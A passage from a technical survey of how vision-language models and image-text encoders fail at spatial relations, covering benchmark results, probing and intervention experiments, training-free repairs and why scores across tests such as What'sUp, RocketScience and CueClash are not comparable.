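That reading is reasonable, and it makes it unlikely that most of GPT-4o's errors come from missing an object. But writing down coordinates is itself an intermediate step, so the experiment shows that GPT-4o can produce the positions when asked for them, not that it had them available when it answered immediately. Half of the benchmark's questions also require comparing two photographs, which the box task doesn't. And the left-to-right order of two boxes can't show whether a model has judged depth correctly.

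A model's written reasoning can mislead testers about why it failed. Sousa and colleagues used another model as a judge to compare the reasoning of nine models with human-made records of the objects and relations in each photograph. Four of the nine got at least 79% of the answers right but had "shortcut rates" above 39%, meaning that the judge often found the reasoning behind a correct answer unfaithful to the scene. The judge agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. A tester can use written reasoning to find possible causes, but then needs to check them by changing the picture.

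### Adding the worker and then moving the worker

Zhou's building-site scenes allow this kind of check because each has three versions: one without a worker, one with a distant worker and one with a nearby worker. For each version, Zhou measured the model's HAZARD margin, which is positive when the model scores HAZARD above SAFE. The change in margin from no worker to a distant worker is the *co-occurrence increment*, and the change from a distant worker to a nearby one is the *relation increment*.

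| Average margin | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scene without a worker | −0.79 | 4.77 |
| Co-occurrence increment | +1.48 | +3.26 |
| Relation increment | +0.62 | +1.03 |
| Co-occurrence increment ÷ relation increment | 2.4 | 3.2 |

For Qwen, adding a worker anywhere in the scene had 2.4 times as much effect as moving that worker into the danger zone (95% interval 2.1 to 2.8). Adding the worker also moved the average score from the SAFE side to the HAZARD side. For InternVL, the 95% interval for the ratio is 2.6 to 4.0.

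Distance had little effect on Qwen's false-alarm rate, which was 77.5% in the quarter of scenes where the distant worker was closest to the excavator and 66.3% in the quarter where the worker was farthest away. If the false alarms had come only from borderline distances, the gap should have been much larger.

The ratio does not show by itself that a model's answers are wrong. Suppose a model's margin is −10 without a worker, −4 with a distant worker and +1 with a nearby one. The ratio is 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2, but the model answers correctly every time. Zhou therefore also reports an offset measure:

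b ÷ Δ

Here b is the average margin with a distant worker, and Δ is the average change in that margin when the worker moves close. In the invented example, b ÷ Δ is −0.8, and the negative sign means that the average scene with a distant worker is on the SAFE side of the threshold. For Qwen, the ratio is 0.68 ÷ 0.62, or 1.1, so the average scene with a distant worker is on the wrong side by slightly more than the average effect of moving the worker. For InternVL, the ratio is 8.03 ÷ 1.03, or 7.8, which explains why the worker's position never changed its answer.

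The two models fail in different ways. Qwen usually answers SAFE until a worker appears, as the co-occurrence explanation predicts. InternVL's margin is already 4.77 without a worker, more than half of its eventual offset of 8.03. It raises a false alarm given just an excavator and a question about danger, so co-occurrence strengthens an existing bias but is not its main source.

This difference also affects Zhou's argument that missing the worker cannot explain most false alarms, because a model that detects no worker has no basis for answering HAZARD. The argument holds for Qwen, which answered HAZARD for only 11.0% of the scenes without a worker, but not for InternVL, which did so for all of them. Better evidence for InternVL is that its margin rose in 83.1% of scenes when Zhou pasted in a distant worker (94.4% for Qwen), so it usually responded to the figure in some way.

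To test whether the prompt's wording caused the bias, Zhou also set the internal representations of some of its words to zero, which made the bias worse. Zeroing the words for the worker raised Qwen's false-alarm rate from 88.2% to 98.6% in that run. The words that describe the task therefore seem to help the model use the picture, although a prompt with zeroed words is unlike its normal input.

### An earlier account of co-occurrence

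Researchers had linked false relations to co-occurrence before anyone measured these increments. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced R-Bench, a set of 11,651 yes-or-no questions about relations in photographs. They looked for three kinds of association, mainly in LLaVA-1.5:

- **Between two relations:** a person who holds a hair dryer is often drying their hair, and the model answered that someone was doing so when they were only holding it.
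- **Between a subject and a relation:** shown a cat in a football kit with a ball, the model agreed that a "soccer player" was kicking the ball but correctly denied that a "cat" was.
- **Between a relation and an object:** people in photographs often ride bicycles, and the model had trouble telling riding a bicycle from walking with one.

In the examples Wu and colleagues plotted, such as relations involving a bus or a bicycle, false answers were more common for relations that occurred together more often. They suggest that the training captions are part of the cause. The 591,753 captions they examined contain an average of 3.6 object words and 1.3 relation words. No relation word appears in 97,522 of them, while 419 have no object word.

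The evidence is mostly a correlation in one old model, and only about a fifth of the relation words in those captions are spatial. It also doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the true relation or detected it but defaulted to a familiar answer. The cat example does suggest a simple test. If changing only the name of an object changes the model's answer about the same picture, the words are influencing its judgement.

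### Reading the distance from internal activity

To find out whether the relation was missing from the models or present but overridden, Zhou looked for the worker's distance in their *activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Zhou trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that gives each activation a weight and adds up the results, to tell near images from far ones. Zhou trained it on four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, then repeated this until every pair had been used for testing.

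The probe worked best on layer 21 of 28 in Qwen's language model. There it separated near from far with an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.681 for the model's answer score. Its balanced accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 55.2% for the answers. For InternVL, the AUROC was 0.913 for the probe and 0.633 for the answer. Both models' activations therefore contained more information about the worker's position than their answers did.

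The comparison favours the probe, though, because the probe was trained on about 284 labelled pairs to make this exact distinction, while the model answered without any such training. This difference may explain part of the gap.

Zhou then used probes to sort Qwen's 263 false alarms by the earliest stage that went wrong. Besides the distance probe, Zhou used probes for the presence of the worker, the presence of the excavator and a hazardous-looking scene in general.

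| Stage | Probe results | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A probe misses the worker or the excavator | 22 (8.4%) |
| Relation | Both objects are present, but the distance probe wrongly indicates "near" | 47 (17.9%) |
| Reasoning | The objects are present, the distance probe indicates "far", and the answer is still HAZARD | 154 (58.6%) |
| Decision | The remaining cases, in which the general hazard probe and the answer disagree | 40 (15.2%) |

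The published rules don't make clear how the last two groups differ, because the first three rows appear to cover every case. By elimination, the distance probe was right in both groups, which together contain 194 of the false alarms (74%). Zhou concludes that Qwen usually had the evidence for a SAFE answer and did not use it.

But the sorting shows where the probes failed, and the model may have failed somewhere else. A distance probe that is right about three-quarters of the time will be right on roughly three-quarters of the false alarms, whatever caused them. The table is consistent with an overridden relation, but it adds little beyond the probe's overall accuracy.

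The object probes were almost perfect, with AUROCs of 1.000 for the worker and 0.999 for the excavator, but they may have learned to recognise the collection a photograph came from instead of the object in it. Zhou drew the training photographs with only a worker from one collection, and those with only an excavator apparently from another. The rise in the hazard score when a worker appears in the same scene is stronger evidence that the model detects the worker.

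### Why readable information may not be usable

A successful probe can predict the relation from the model's activations, but the model may not use the same information. The probe may also be detecting something that happens to accompany the relation.

Zhou tested this by applying the distance probe, without retraining, to the 140 unedited photographs. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.521, barely above chance, and the AUROC of the model's own answer score was only 0.557. For ordinary photographs, then, there is no direct evidence that Qwen encodes the correct relation but gives an answer that contradicts it. The results could be explained equally well if Qwen doesn't encode the relation.

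Zhou attributes the drop to differences between the edited and unedited pictures. The edited ones show one upright worker moving along a strip of ground, while the unedited ones have several workers, varied viewpoints and labels based on human judgement. The drop could also have occurred because the probe learned where the worker was in the frame. Zhou's software put the distant worker as far from the excavator as the scene allowed, which would often be near the edge of the picture. A probe could use that position without comparing the worker with the excavator. A tester could check this by keeping the worker still and moving the excavator.

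The general hazard probe performed better on the unedited photographs, with an AUROC of 0.793. But Zhou trained it on natural photographs that included 50 violations, and the whole source collection has only 70, all of which are in the test. The score may partly reflect photographs used to train the probe.

Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence of what it uses than reading them. When Zhou swapped the activations at the end of the prompt between the near and far images of a pair, the difference in their hazard scores reversed, so these activations carry the information that decides the answer. But Zhou did not find a small part of the network that causes the false alarms. Removing individual neurons or groups of *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions, either changed little or lowered the scores of near and far images together. The cause seems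 to be spread through the network, although a model can also compensate for a removed part by using another route.

### Correcting the answer with the probe

If the activations contain the distance, a correction could use it. Zhou found a direction in the activations that was associated with high hazard scores on far images, and shifted the activations against it whenever the distance probe put the chance of "near" below 25%. These are the results for Qwen in the lower-resolution run, where the starting figures differ slightly from those in the main test:

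| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.6% | 21.7% |
| Higher threshold | 77.5% | 35.5% |
| Shift on every image | 57.4% | 70.1% |
| Shift only where the probe indicates "far" | 77.5% | 57.5% |

The fair comparison is between the second and last rows, which have equal sensitivity. At that sensitivity, the correction raised specificity from 0.36 to 0.58. Shifting every image did no better overall than changing the threshold, so the gain came from using the probe to choose which images to shift.

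This makes the correction only as good as the probe. On the edited pairs, the probe had a balanced accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 67.5% for the corrected model, so a user with a reliable probe would do better to use its answer directly. On unedited photographs, the probe's accuracy was close to chance, so there is little reason to expect the correction to help. The correction also changed none of InternVL's answers, because the shifts were too small to overcome the model's large offset.

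The experiment does show that adding position information can improve the decision more than a new threshold can. That information could also come from outside the model. Zhou suggests that a geometric program could control the answer, which would remove the need for a probe but bring back the problems of detecting objects and judging depth.

### When captions cannot reach left and right

A contrastive encoder divides a picture into patches, computes a list of features for each, and combines, or *pools*, these lists into the single vector that a search engine stores. In their study of ten encoders, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou distinguish two ways an encoder can fail to tell left from right. In an *access failure*, the image vector contains the information, but it doesn't affect how well the image matches a caption. In a *pooling failure*, the information is present in the patch features but lost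 when they are combined.

Their test for an access failure uses mirror images. Let z be the vector of a photograph and z′ the vector of its mirror image. The researchers split z into two parts:

- the part that mirroring leaves alone, z₊ = (z + z′) ÷ 2
- the part that mirroring reverses, z₋ = (z − z′) ÷ 2

A caption's score for an image is the inner product of the caption vector t with the image vector. The difference between its scores for the photograph and the mirror image is therefore

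t · z − t · z′ = 2(t · z₋)

A caption's scores for the two images can differ only because of z₋. Suppose vectors had two numbers, with z = (0.8, 0.3) and z′ = (0.8, −0.3). The second number records the arrangement, and z₋ is (0, 0.3). A caption vector of (1, 0) would score both images 0.8, even though the image vectors differ.

The real encoders behaved much like this on What'sUp's photographs of two objects. A linear probe trained on z₋ told left from right 77 to 99% of the time, depending on the encoder. The wrong-caption control showed that the captions had no detectable effect.

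Poorly worded captions might have caused the failures, so Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tried 22 pairs of ordinary phrases, which scored 48 to 56%. They then searched a million captions for each encoder, choosing the best pair on half of the objects and testing it on the other half. Nine encoders stayed near chance. For the tenth, ConvNeXt-CLIP, the search found captions that scored a median of 67.8%, but the best one was ungrammatical and began "somewhat a picture of the the blanket". Captions can therefore be used to retrieve information about the relation from ConvNeXt-CLIP, though not captions a person would normally write. Captions that the search didn't try might still work for the other nine encoders.

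The access failure also applies only to simple pictures. On the cluttered photographs of *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, a probe on the image vector scored 48 to 53%, no better than the blind baseline. Restricting the test to common pairs of objects barely raised the score. A method that used the patch features scored 72 to 75% on the same restricted set, so the pictures and labels were usable.

### When pooling loses left and right

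Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested for a pooling failure with their 300 sets of rotated pictures. Half a turn swaps the positions of the two objects, so a readout has to identify which object is at which end.

A probe on the image vector could tell whether the objects were side by side or one above the other at least 99.8% of the time, but it correctly identified which object was on the left only 46 to 59% of the time. When it had to choose among all four arrangements, it scored 48 to 51%, about what a system would get by telling side by side from one above the other and then guessing the order. A readout from the patch features chose the right arrangement 81 to 99% of the time.

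A linear probe might have missed information stored in a more complicated form, so the researchers also tried three kinds of nonlinear classifier. Only one encoder, RN50-CLIP, exceeded the 60% threshold they had set for success, reaching just 61%. To check that the classifiers could find such a signal, the researchers planted an artificial one of similar strength in the vectors. The classifiers recovered it at least 97.8% of the time, so the problem is probably in the image vectors.

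The difference from What'sUp may come from the photographs. In What'sUp, one object changes position between photographs and the other stays still, so the image vector could encode the first object's position without encoding the relation between the two. The rotated pictures remove that cue. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou do not establish why pooling discards the information.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the problem is unavoidable, and present a proof that no encoder of this kind can correctly represent both an image's objects and their spatial relations in a single vector. The central step is that the vector for a cup and a table together must be close to the sum of the vectors for each alone, which leaves too little freedom to represent every arrangement consistently.

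This step of the proof requires the combined vector to match the cup and the table as closely as possible, which is more than a search engine needs. A useful encoder only has to match them better than it matches absent objects, and this weaker requirement leaves more freedom to represent position. The probe results on What'sUp also show that real image vectors can carry some information about left and right. The proof is therefore a reason to expect difficulty, but it does not show what any particular encoder can do.

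### Recovering positions from the patches

Both failures occur after the encoder has computed its patch features, so Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's repair returns to those features. Each patch j has a horizontal position x, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and a feature vector p. The method stores one extra vector for left and right:

X = average of xⱼpⱼ over all patches, rescaled to a standard length

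For the query "a dog to the left of a sofa", it then adds a spatial term to the ordinary score:

X · t(sofa) − X · t(dog)

Here t(sofa) and t(dog) are the text vectors for the two names. The term is positive if the patches that match "sofa" are farther right than those that match "dog", which moves the photograph up the ranking, and negative if the objects are the other way round. The word "left" only determines which name comes first in the subtraction, so the encoder doesn't need to understand it. A second stored vector does the same for height.

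The method requires no training. It produced the earlier result in which encoders ranked the correct photograph higher than a left-right competitor 87.4% of the time, compared with 51.7% without it. For above and below, the average rose from 51.5% to 84.4%. These scores may be higher than they would be with human labels, because the test's labels come from the centres of the objects' boxes and the method estimates something very similar.

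The repair also needs the names of the two objects and the relation as separate inputs. When a simple program extracted them from freely worded queries, it succeeded for only 37% of left-right queries, and average accuracy fell to 62.8%. The extra vectors triple the size of the search index, or double it with compression. The method has trouble with several instances of an object and does not cover front and behind.

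Kang and colleagues also use the patches, but they compare every patch with every word and train a small network to score the resulting map. This raised accuracy on What'sUp from 30.5% to 63.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. The method needs all the patch features for every comparison, so it is harder to use in a large search engine than one or two extra vectors.

### Training on spatial captions

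Another option is to train the encoder on more captions that mention position. Besides the three attempts at further training described earlier, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 images, varying the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation from none to all. Given a single caption, the models chose the correct What'sUp photograph 50.0% of the time on average, and a larger share of spatial captions made no difference.

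The model may fail because its text vectors for "left" and "right" are almost parallel. Even when every caption stated a relation, their cosine similarity was 0.987, where 1 means the same direction. Training rewards a model for matching each image with its own caption among many others. If the other captions mention different objects, the model can succeed without distinguishing the two words.

The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which each training batch that contained a photograph also contained its mirror image, with "left" and "right" swapped in the caption. The models could not pick the correct caption from the objects alone. Before the runs, the researchers decided to count 70% or more as success and 55% or less as failure. The three models scored 47 to 53%. A probe could still tell left from right using their image vectors about 71% of the time, so the models had learned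 something about position but did not use it to match images with captions.

These null results apply to small models and limited data. The mirror-image experiment used only 65,536 training examples, and one of the 1,023 examples competing with each photograph was its mirror image. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cite another study in which small encoders did learn left and right from simple synthetic data. Adding spatial captions was not enough here, but larger models or a different training objective might succeed.

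## How models score on these tests

In 2022, models scored about 70% on *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, compared with about 95% for people and 50% for guessing. In 2023, Kamath, Hessel and Chang tested 18 models on What'sUp and on their two sets of everyday photographs. A version of BLIP trained to answer questions about images got 56% right overall, while people got 99%. Guessing would score 25% on What'sUp and 50% on the other two sets.

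Later models do better on both tests. Ma and colleagues give these accuracies on *Visual Spatial Reasoning*:

| Model | Answering immediately | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | – | 84.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after their spatial training | – | 84.8% |

The top scores are too close to rank, because a test of about 2,200 captions has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. All are roughly 10 points below the human score. The false captions are hard negatives because they name objects that are in the picture, but a single accuracy figure combines them with the true captions, so it doesn't show how often models reject the false ones.

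Liu and colleagues report in *RECAP* that Qwen3-VL-8B picked the right relation from four options for 93.5% of What'sUp photographs, InternVL3.5-8B for 65.0% and LLaVA-1.5-7B for 56.5%. This score isolates hard negatives because all three wrong options are false statements about objects that are present.

### RocketScience: encoders, direct answers and reasoning

The wrong options in RocketScience are also hard negatives, but a model meets them only in forced choices. These are some of the group scores in *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, as percentages:

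| Kind of model | Model | Horizontal | Depth | Proximity | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96 | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| Contrastive encoder | NegCLIP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contrastive encoder | CoCa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers immediately | GPT-4o | 8 | 24 | 40 | 19 |
| Answers immediately | Llama 4 Maverick | 17 | 5 | 52 | 20 |
| Answers immediately | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 | 11 | 52 | 24 |
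| Prompted to reason | Llama 4 Maverick | 53 | 21 | 64 | 44 |
| Prompted to reason | GPT-4o | 44 | 39 | 56 | 51 |
| Trained to reason | GLM-4.1V-9B | 77 | 42 | 40 | 64 |
| Trained to reason | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 76 | 76 | 83 |
| Trained to reason | o4-mini | 97 | 89 | 68 | 89 |

Random guessing would give the encoders a score of 17% and the other models about 6%. Reasoning affected scores more than size or specialised training did. GLM-4.1V-9B, a small open model, beat GPT-4o even when GPT-4o reasoned first. SpaceOm, an open model trained for spatial tasks, scored 1%.

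The strongest model, o4-mini, had its lowest score, 68%, on proximity, where people made no errors. That score is imprecise. All proximity scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests the category has only 25 groups. If so, the 95% interval for o4-mini's score runs from about 48% to 83%.

### False alarms and withheld answers

In *RECAP*, Liu and colleagues examined hard negatives more closely by asking models about each statement separately and reporting how often the models accepted false ones. They also tried to reduce false alarms by withholding the most doubtful fifth of a model's answers.

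The usual way to choose which answers to withhold is by confidence. If S is log P(yes) − log P(no), an answer is doubtful when S is close to zero. *RECAP* instead asks the model about the opposite relation as well and calculates the evidence for its original answer:

- **For a "yes":** S(claim) − S(opposite) − penalty
- **For a "no":** the largest of −S(claim), S(opposite) and the penalty

The penalty is zero for every relation except "on", where denying that the cup is above the table counts at half weight. The method withholds the answers that have the least evidence.

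Suppose a model is asked whether a lamp is to the left of a chair in two pictures, and answers "yes" both times. For the first picture, S is 4 for "left" and 5 for "right", so the evidence is 4 − 5 = −1. For the second, S is 1 for "left" and −3 for "right", so the evidence is 1 − (−3) = 4. A tester going by confidence would withhold the second answer first, because its S for "left" is lower. *RECAP* withholds the first answer first, because S is higher for "right" than for "left" in that picture.

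The method uses a labelled fifth of the data to set the cut-off and to determine whether low confidence should also count against an answer. It included confidence for Qwen3-VL-8B in 39 of 40 random splits, and never for the other two models.

The table shows the share of statements that each model accepted. The first two columns cover all of a model's answers, and some of those figures were calculated from the published error rates and yes rates. The last two columns cover the answers that remain after about a fifth are withheld.

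| Model and test | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | False accepted, withholding by confidence | False accepted, withholding by *RECAP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, *Visual Spatial Reasoning* | 81% | 21.8% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, What'sUp | 96% | 27.4% | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, *Visual Spatial Reasoning* | 98% | 86.3% | 94.6% | 80.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, What'sUp | 99% | 78% | 82.8% | 70.4% |
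| LLaVA-1.5-7B, *Visual Spatial Reasoning* | 90% | 67.2% | 72.5% | 54.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, What'sUp | 96% | 69% | 75.8% | 58.0% |

For InternVL3.5-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, withholding the least confident answers raised the false-alarm rate. Their wrong "yes" answers often had the highest confidence, so the withheld answers included many correct rejections. *RECAP* lowered the rate in all six cases.

Withholding a fifth of the answers has a limited effect on accuracy when a model is usually wrong. InternVL3.5-8B judged about 41% of the What'sUp statements correctly, so even if every withheld answer were wrong, its accuracy would rise to only about 51%. *RECAP* reached 51.4%, though the 41% and 51.4% figures are averages over slightly different samples. Nearly all the answers it withheld were therefore wrong, but so were nearly half of those that remained.

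The method also does poorly on depth. On What'sUp's front-and-behind statements, withholding answers by relation evidence alone, instead of by confidence, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's false-alarm rate from 16.5% to 27.3%. A simpler rule sometimes does better. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier that used only the model's confidence and whether it had said "yes" or "no". With this classifier, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the remaining What'sUp answers was 94.0%, compared with 85.7% with *RECAP*. The classifier probably learned to treat "yes" answers as less reliable, which works well on a test where three statements in four are false but might fail on another test.

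### CueClash: when the picture suggests the wrong relation

Some spatial relations are hard to judge because a flat picture distorts them. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tests this with computer-generated scenes of four to eight coloured shapes on a flat floor. In one scene, the question is whether a pink cube would fit between a cylinder and a sphere. The cube looks too big in the image, where it is 132 pixels wide and the gap is 60, because it is much closer to the camera. On the floor, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so it would fit. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it would not.

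For each of five relations, Dan chose a simple cue that a model could read from the picture without working out the layout of the scene:

| Relation | When it holds | Cue in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Closer | One object is nearer the camera | It covers more pixels |
| Taller | One object is taller | It is taller in pixels |
| Touching | The objects' surfaces meet | Their visible outlines almost meet |
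| Between | One object is nearly in line with two others on the floor | It looks nearly in line with them |
| Fits | The gap is at least as wide as the object | The gap is at least as wide in pixels |

The cue gives the right answer for exactly half of the true statements and half of the false ones. A model that always follows it therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing. The *shortcut gap* is a model's accuracy where the cue is right minus its accuracy where the cue is wrong. These are the results for 600 statements of medium difficulty, with the models set to low reasoning effort:

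| Model | Accuracy | Cue right | Cue wrong | Shortcut gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7% | 96.3% | 75.0% | 21.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 96.0% | 61.0% | 35.0 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 81.7% | 94.0% | 69.3% | 24.7 points |

The gaps ranged from 18 to 37 points across the three levels of difficulty. Dan collected no human answers, so it is unclear how many of these pictures would also mislead people. The false statements are hard negatives, but the gap combines true and false statements, so it does not measure performance on the false ones alone.

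A gap could also appear if the cue-wrong items were harder for other reasons. For "touching", a third object hides the point of contact in every cue-wrong case where the objects touch. For "between", the false cue-wrong statements are the ones closest to the borderline. Without these two relations, the gaps at medium difficulty are 11.7 points for Opus 5.5, 27.2 for GPT-5.5 and 20.6 for Gemini.

"Fits" gives the best evidence, with gaps of 32, 65 and 45 points. These shrank to 24, 56 and 29 points after Dan adjusted for clutter, occlusion, closeness to the borderline and other measured sources of difficulty. GPT-5.5 got 33% of the cue-wrong "fits" items right, worse than guessing. At high reasoning effort, it got 57%, and the gap for Opus 5.5 fell from 32 points to 10.

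The errors on "fits" come from two kinds of items. In the first, a distant object looks narrow enough to fit a gap but is too wide, and a model can answer correctly by allowing for distance. Opus 5.5 was right on 83% of these items, GPT-5.5 on 47% and Gemini on 43%. In the second, the object fits but looks too wide, usually because the gap extends away from the camera and perspective makes it look narrower. Allowing for distance alone does not correct this. Opus 5.5 was right on 53% of these items, GPT-5.5 on 20% and Gemini on 57%.

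### What coordinates change

Dan then gave the models the same scenes in other forms. The table shows the shortcut gap in points over all five relations:

| What the model received | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 21.3 | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Picture and exact pixel measurements | 15.0 | 30.7 | 24.3 |
| Picture, pixel measurements and distances from the camera | 15.7 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
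| Picture and a map of the scene from above | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Picture and floor coordinates | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Floor coordinates and exact definitions, without the picture | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

In the last row, the models were right 99 to 100% of the time. They could apply the relations to a known layout, so most of their errors came from failing to work out the layout from the picture. The definitions mattered mainly for "between", which the models tended to apply more loosely than the test's definition allowed.

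This seems to contradict the RocketScience researchers' conclusion that GPT-4o had trouble inferring relations, not locating objects. But a model can read the left-to-right order of objects' boxes directly from the picture, while judging whether a cube fits through a gap also requires the depth of three objects.

When Dan asked the models to draw each scene from above, they usually put the objects in the right order of depth but too close together in depth. At medium difficulty, Opus 5.5's maps kept 83% of the true depth relative to width, Gemini's kept 63% and GPT-5.5's kept 61%. Copying positions straight from the picture would also keep 61%. But a model's map poorly predicted which "fits" items it got wrong, so the compressed depth may accompany the errors without causing them.

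The models made similar errors on real photographs. CV-Bench, an existing test, asks which of two objects is nearer to a third. In 119 of its 600 photographs, the object that looks nearer in the picture is farther away. GPT-5.5 scored 90.3% on the whole set but about 52% on those 119, where guessing would score 50%. The gap between those photographs and the other 481 was 48 points for GPT-5.5, 28 for Gemini and 19 for Opus 5.5. Dan did not adjust these gaps for difficulty, so they may overstate how much apparent nearness influenced the models.

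### SpatialChain: right answers with unreliable reasoning

A model can also answer correctly despite a mistake in its reasoning, and SpatialChain reports a *shortcut rate* meant to reveal this. Sousa and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the faithfulness of each model's reasoning from 0 to 1. The shortcut rate is the share of correct answers whose reasoning scored 0.5 or less.

| Model | Accuracy | Shortcut rate |
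|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3% | 58.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3% | 47.3% |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on SpatialChain | 85.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training on SpatialChain | 82.2% | 19.4% |

Always answering "yes" would score 63%, and the main results include no human accuracy. The test does not report hard negatives separately.

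The two most accurate untrained models, InternVL3.5-4B and GLM-4.1-9B, had two of the three highest shortcut rates. GPT-5.4 had the lowest accuracy and the lowest shortcut rate among the untrained models. A second judge, GPT-5.6, was stricter but ranked the models similarly. The shortcut rate does not show that a model relied on co-occurrence, because a score of 0.5 typically went to reasoning that just restated the question, and a model could write that after judging the picture correctly.

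Training on SpatialChain's examples raised accuracy and lowered the shortcut rate, but part of the accuracy gain came from answering "yes" more often. Qwen3-VL-4B improved from 77.7% to 91.3% on questions whose answer was "yes" and fell from 79.6% to 66.6% on the others. Its balanced accuracy barely changed, from 78.7% to 79.0%. Qwen3-VL-8B's balanced accuracy rose more, from 78.3% to 82.2%. After training, Qwen3-VL-4B also scored 7.3 points lower on one other spatial test and 3.4 points lower on another.

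### Why the scores do not fit on one scale

*Ropedia Xperience 2* (Ropedia Research Team, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than GPT-5.5, correctly answered 92.8% of questions about relative position in scanned homes and other real places. This does not show that GPT-6 Astra is better at spatial relations than o4-mini, which scored 89% on RocketScience, because the two tests use different questions and scoring methods. The Ropedia score also comes from only about 83 questions and does not isolate hard negatives. The older o3 answered one more question correctly than GPT-6 Astra.

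The tests differ in what guessing would score, how well people do and what role hard negatives play:

| Test | What counts as correct | Guessing | People | Does the main score isolate hard negatives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual Spatial Reasoning* | One true-or-false judgement | 50% | About 95% | No, but the false-alarm rate does |
| What'sUp | The right caption out of four | 25% | 100% on the 100 items checked | Yes |
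| RocketScience | All four choices in a group | 17% for encoders, 6% for other models | 95% | Yes, in forced choices |
| CueClash | One true-or-false judgement | 50% | Not measured | No |
| SpatialChain | One yes-or-no answer | 50%, or 63% for always "yes" | Not in the main results | No |

Changing the question can change the score for the same model and photographs. InternVL3.5-8B chose the right relation for 65% of the What'sUp photographs, but was right only about 41% of the time when it judged the same relations one at a time. Its tendency to say "yes" doesn't show in the first format but greatly lowers its score in the second, where most of the statements are false and always answering "no" would score 75%.

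Adjusting for chance does not solve the problem. A common adjustment is

(score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

which turns guessing into 0 and a perfect score into 1. It gives InternVL3.5-8B about 0.53 for choosing among four relations and −0.18 for judging them one at a time, so the same model still looks both fairly capable and worse than useless.

Group scores are also hard to compare with scores on single questions. GPT-4o scored 78.7% on *Visual Spatial Reasoning* and 19% on RocketScience when answering immediately. Much of that drop comes from having to get four answers right at once. If the four answers were independent and equally likely to be right, a group score of 19% would correspond to about 66% on each question. Real answers are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

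Even the scores within one table may not be fully comparable. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* notes that its scoring method makes the task slightly harder for the encoders than for the other models.
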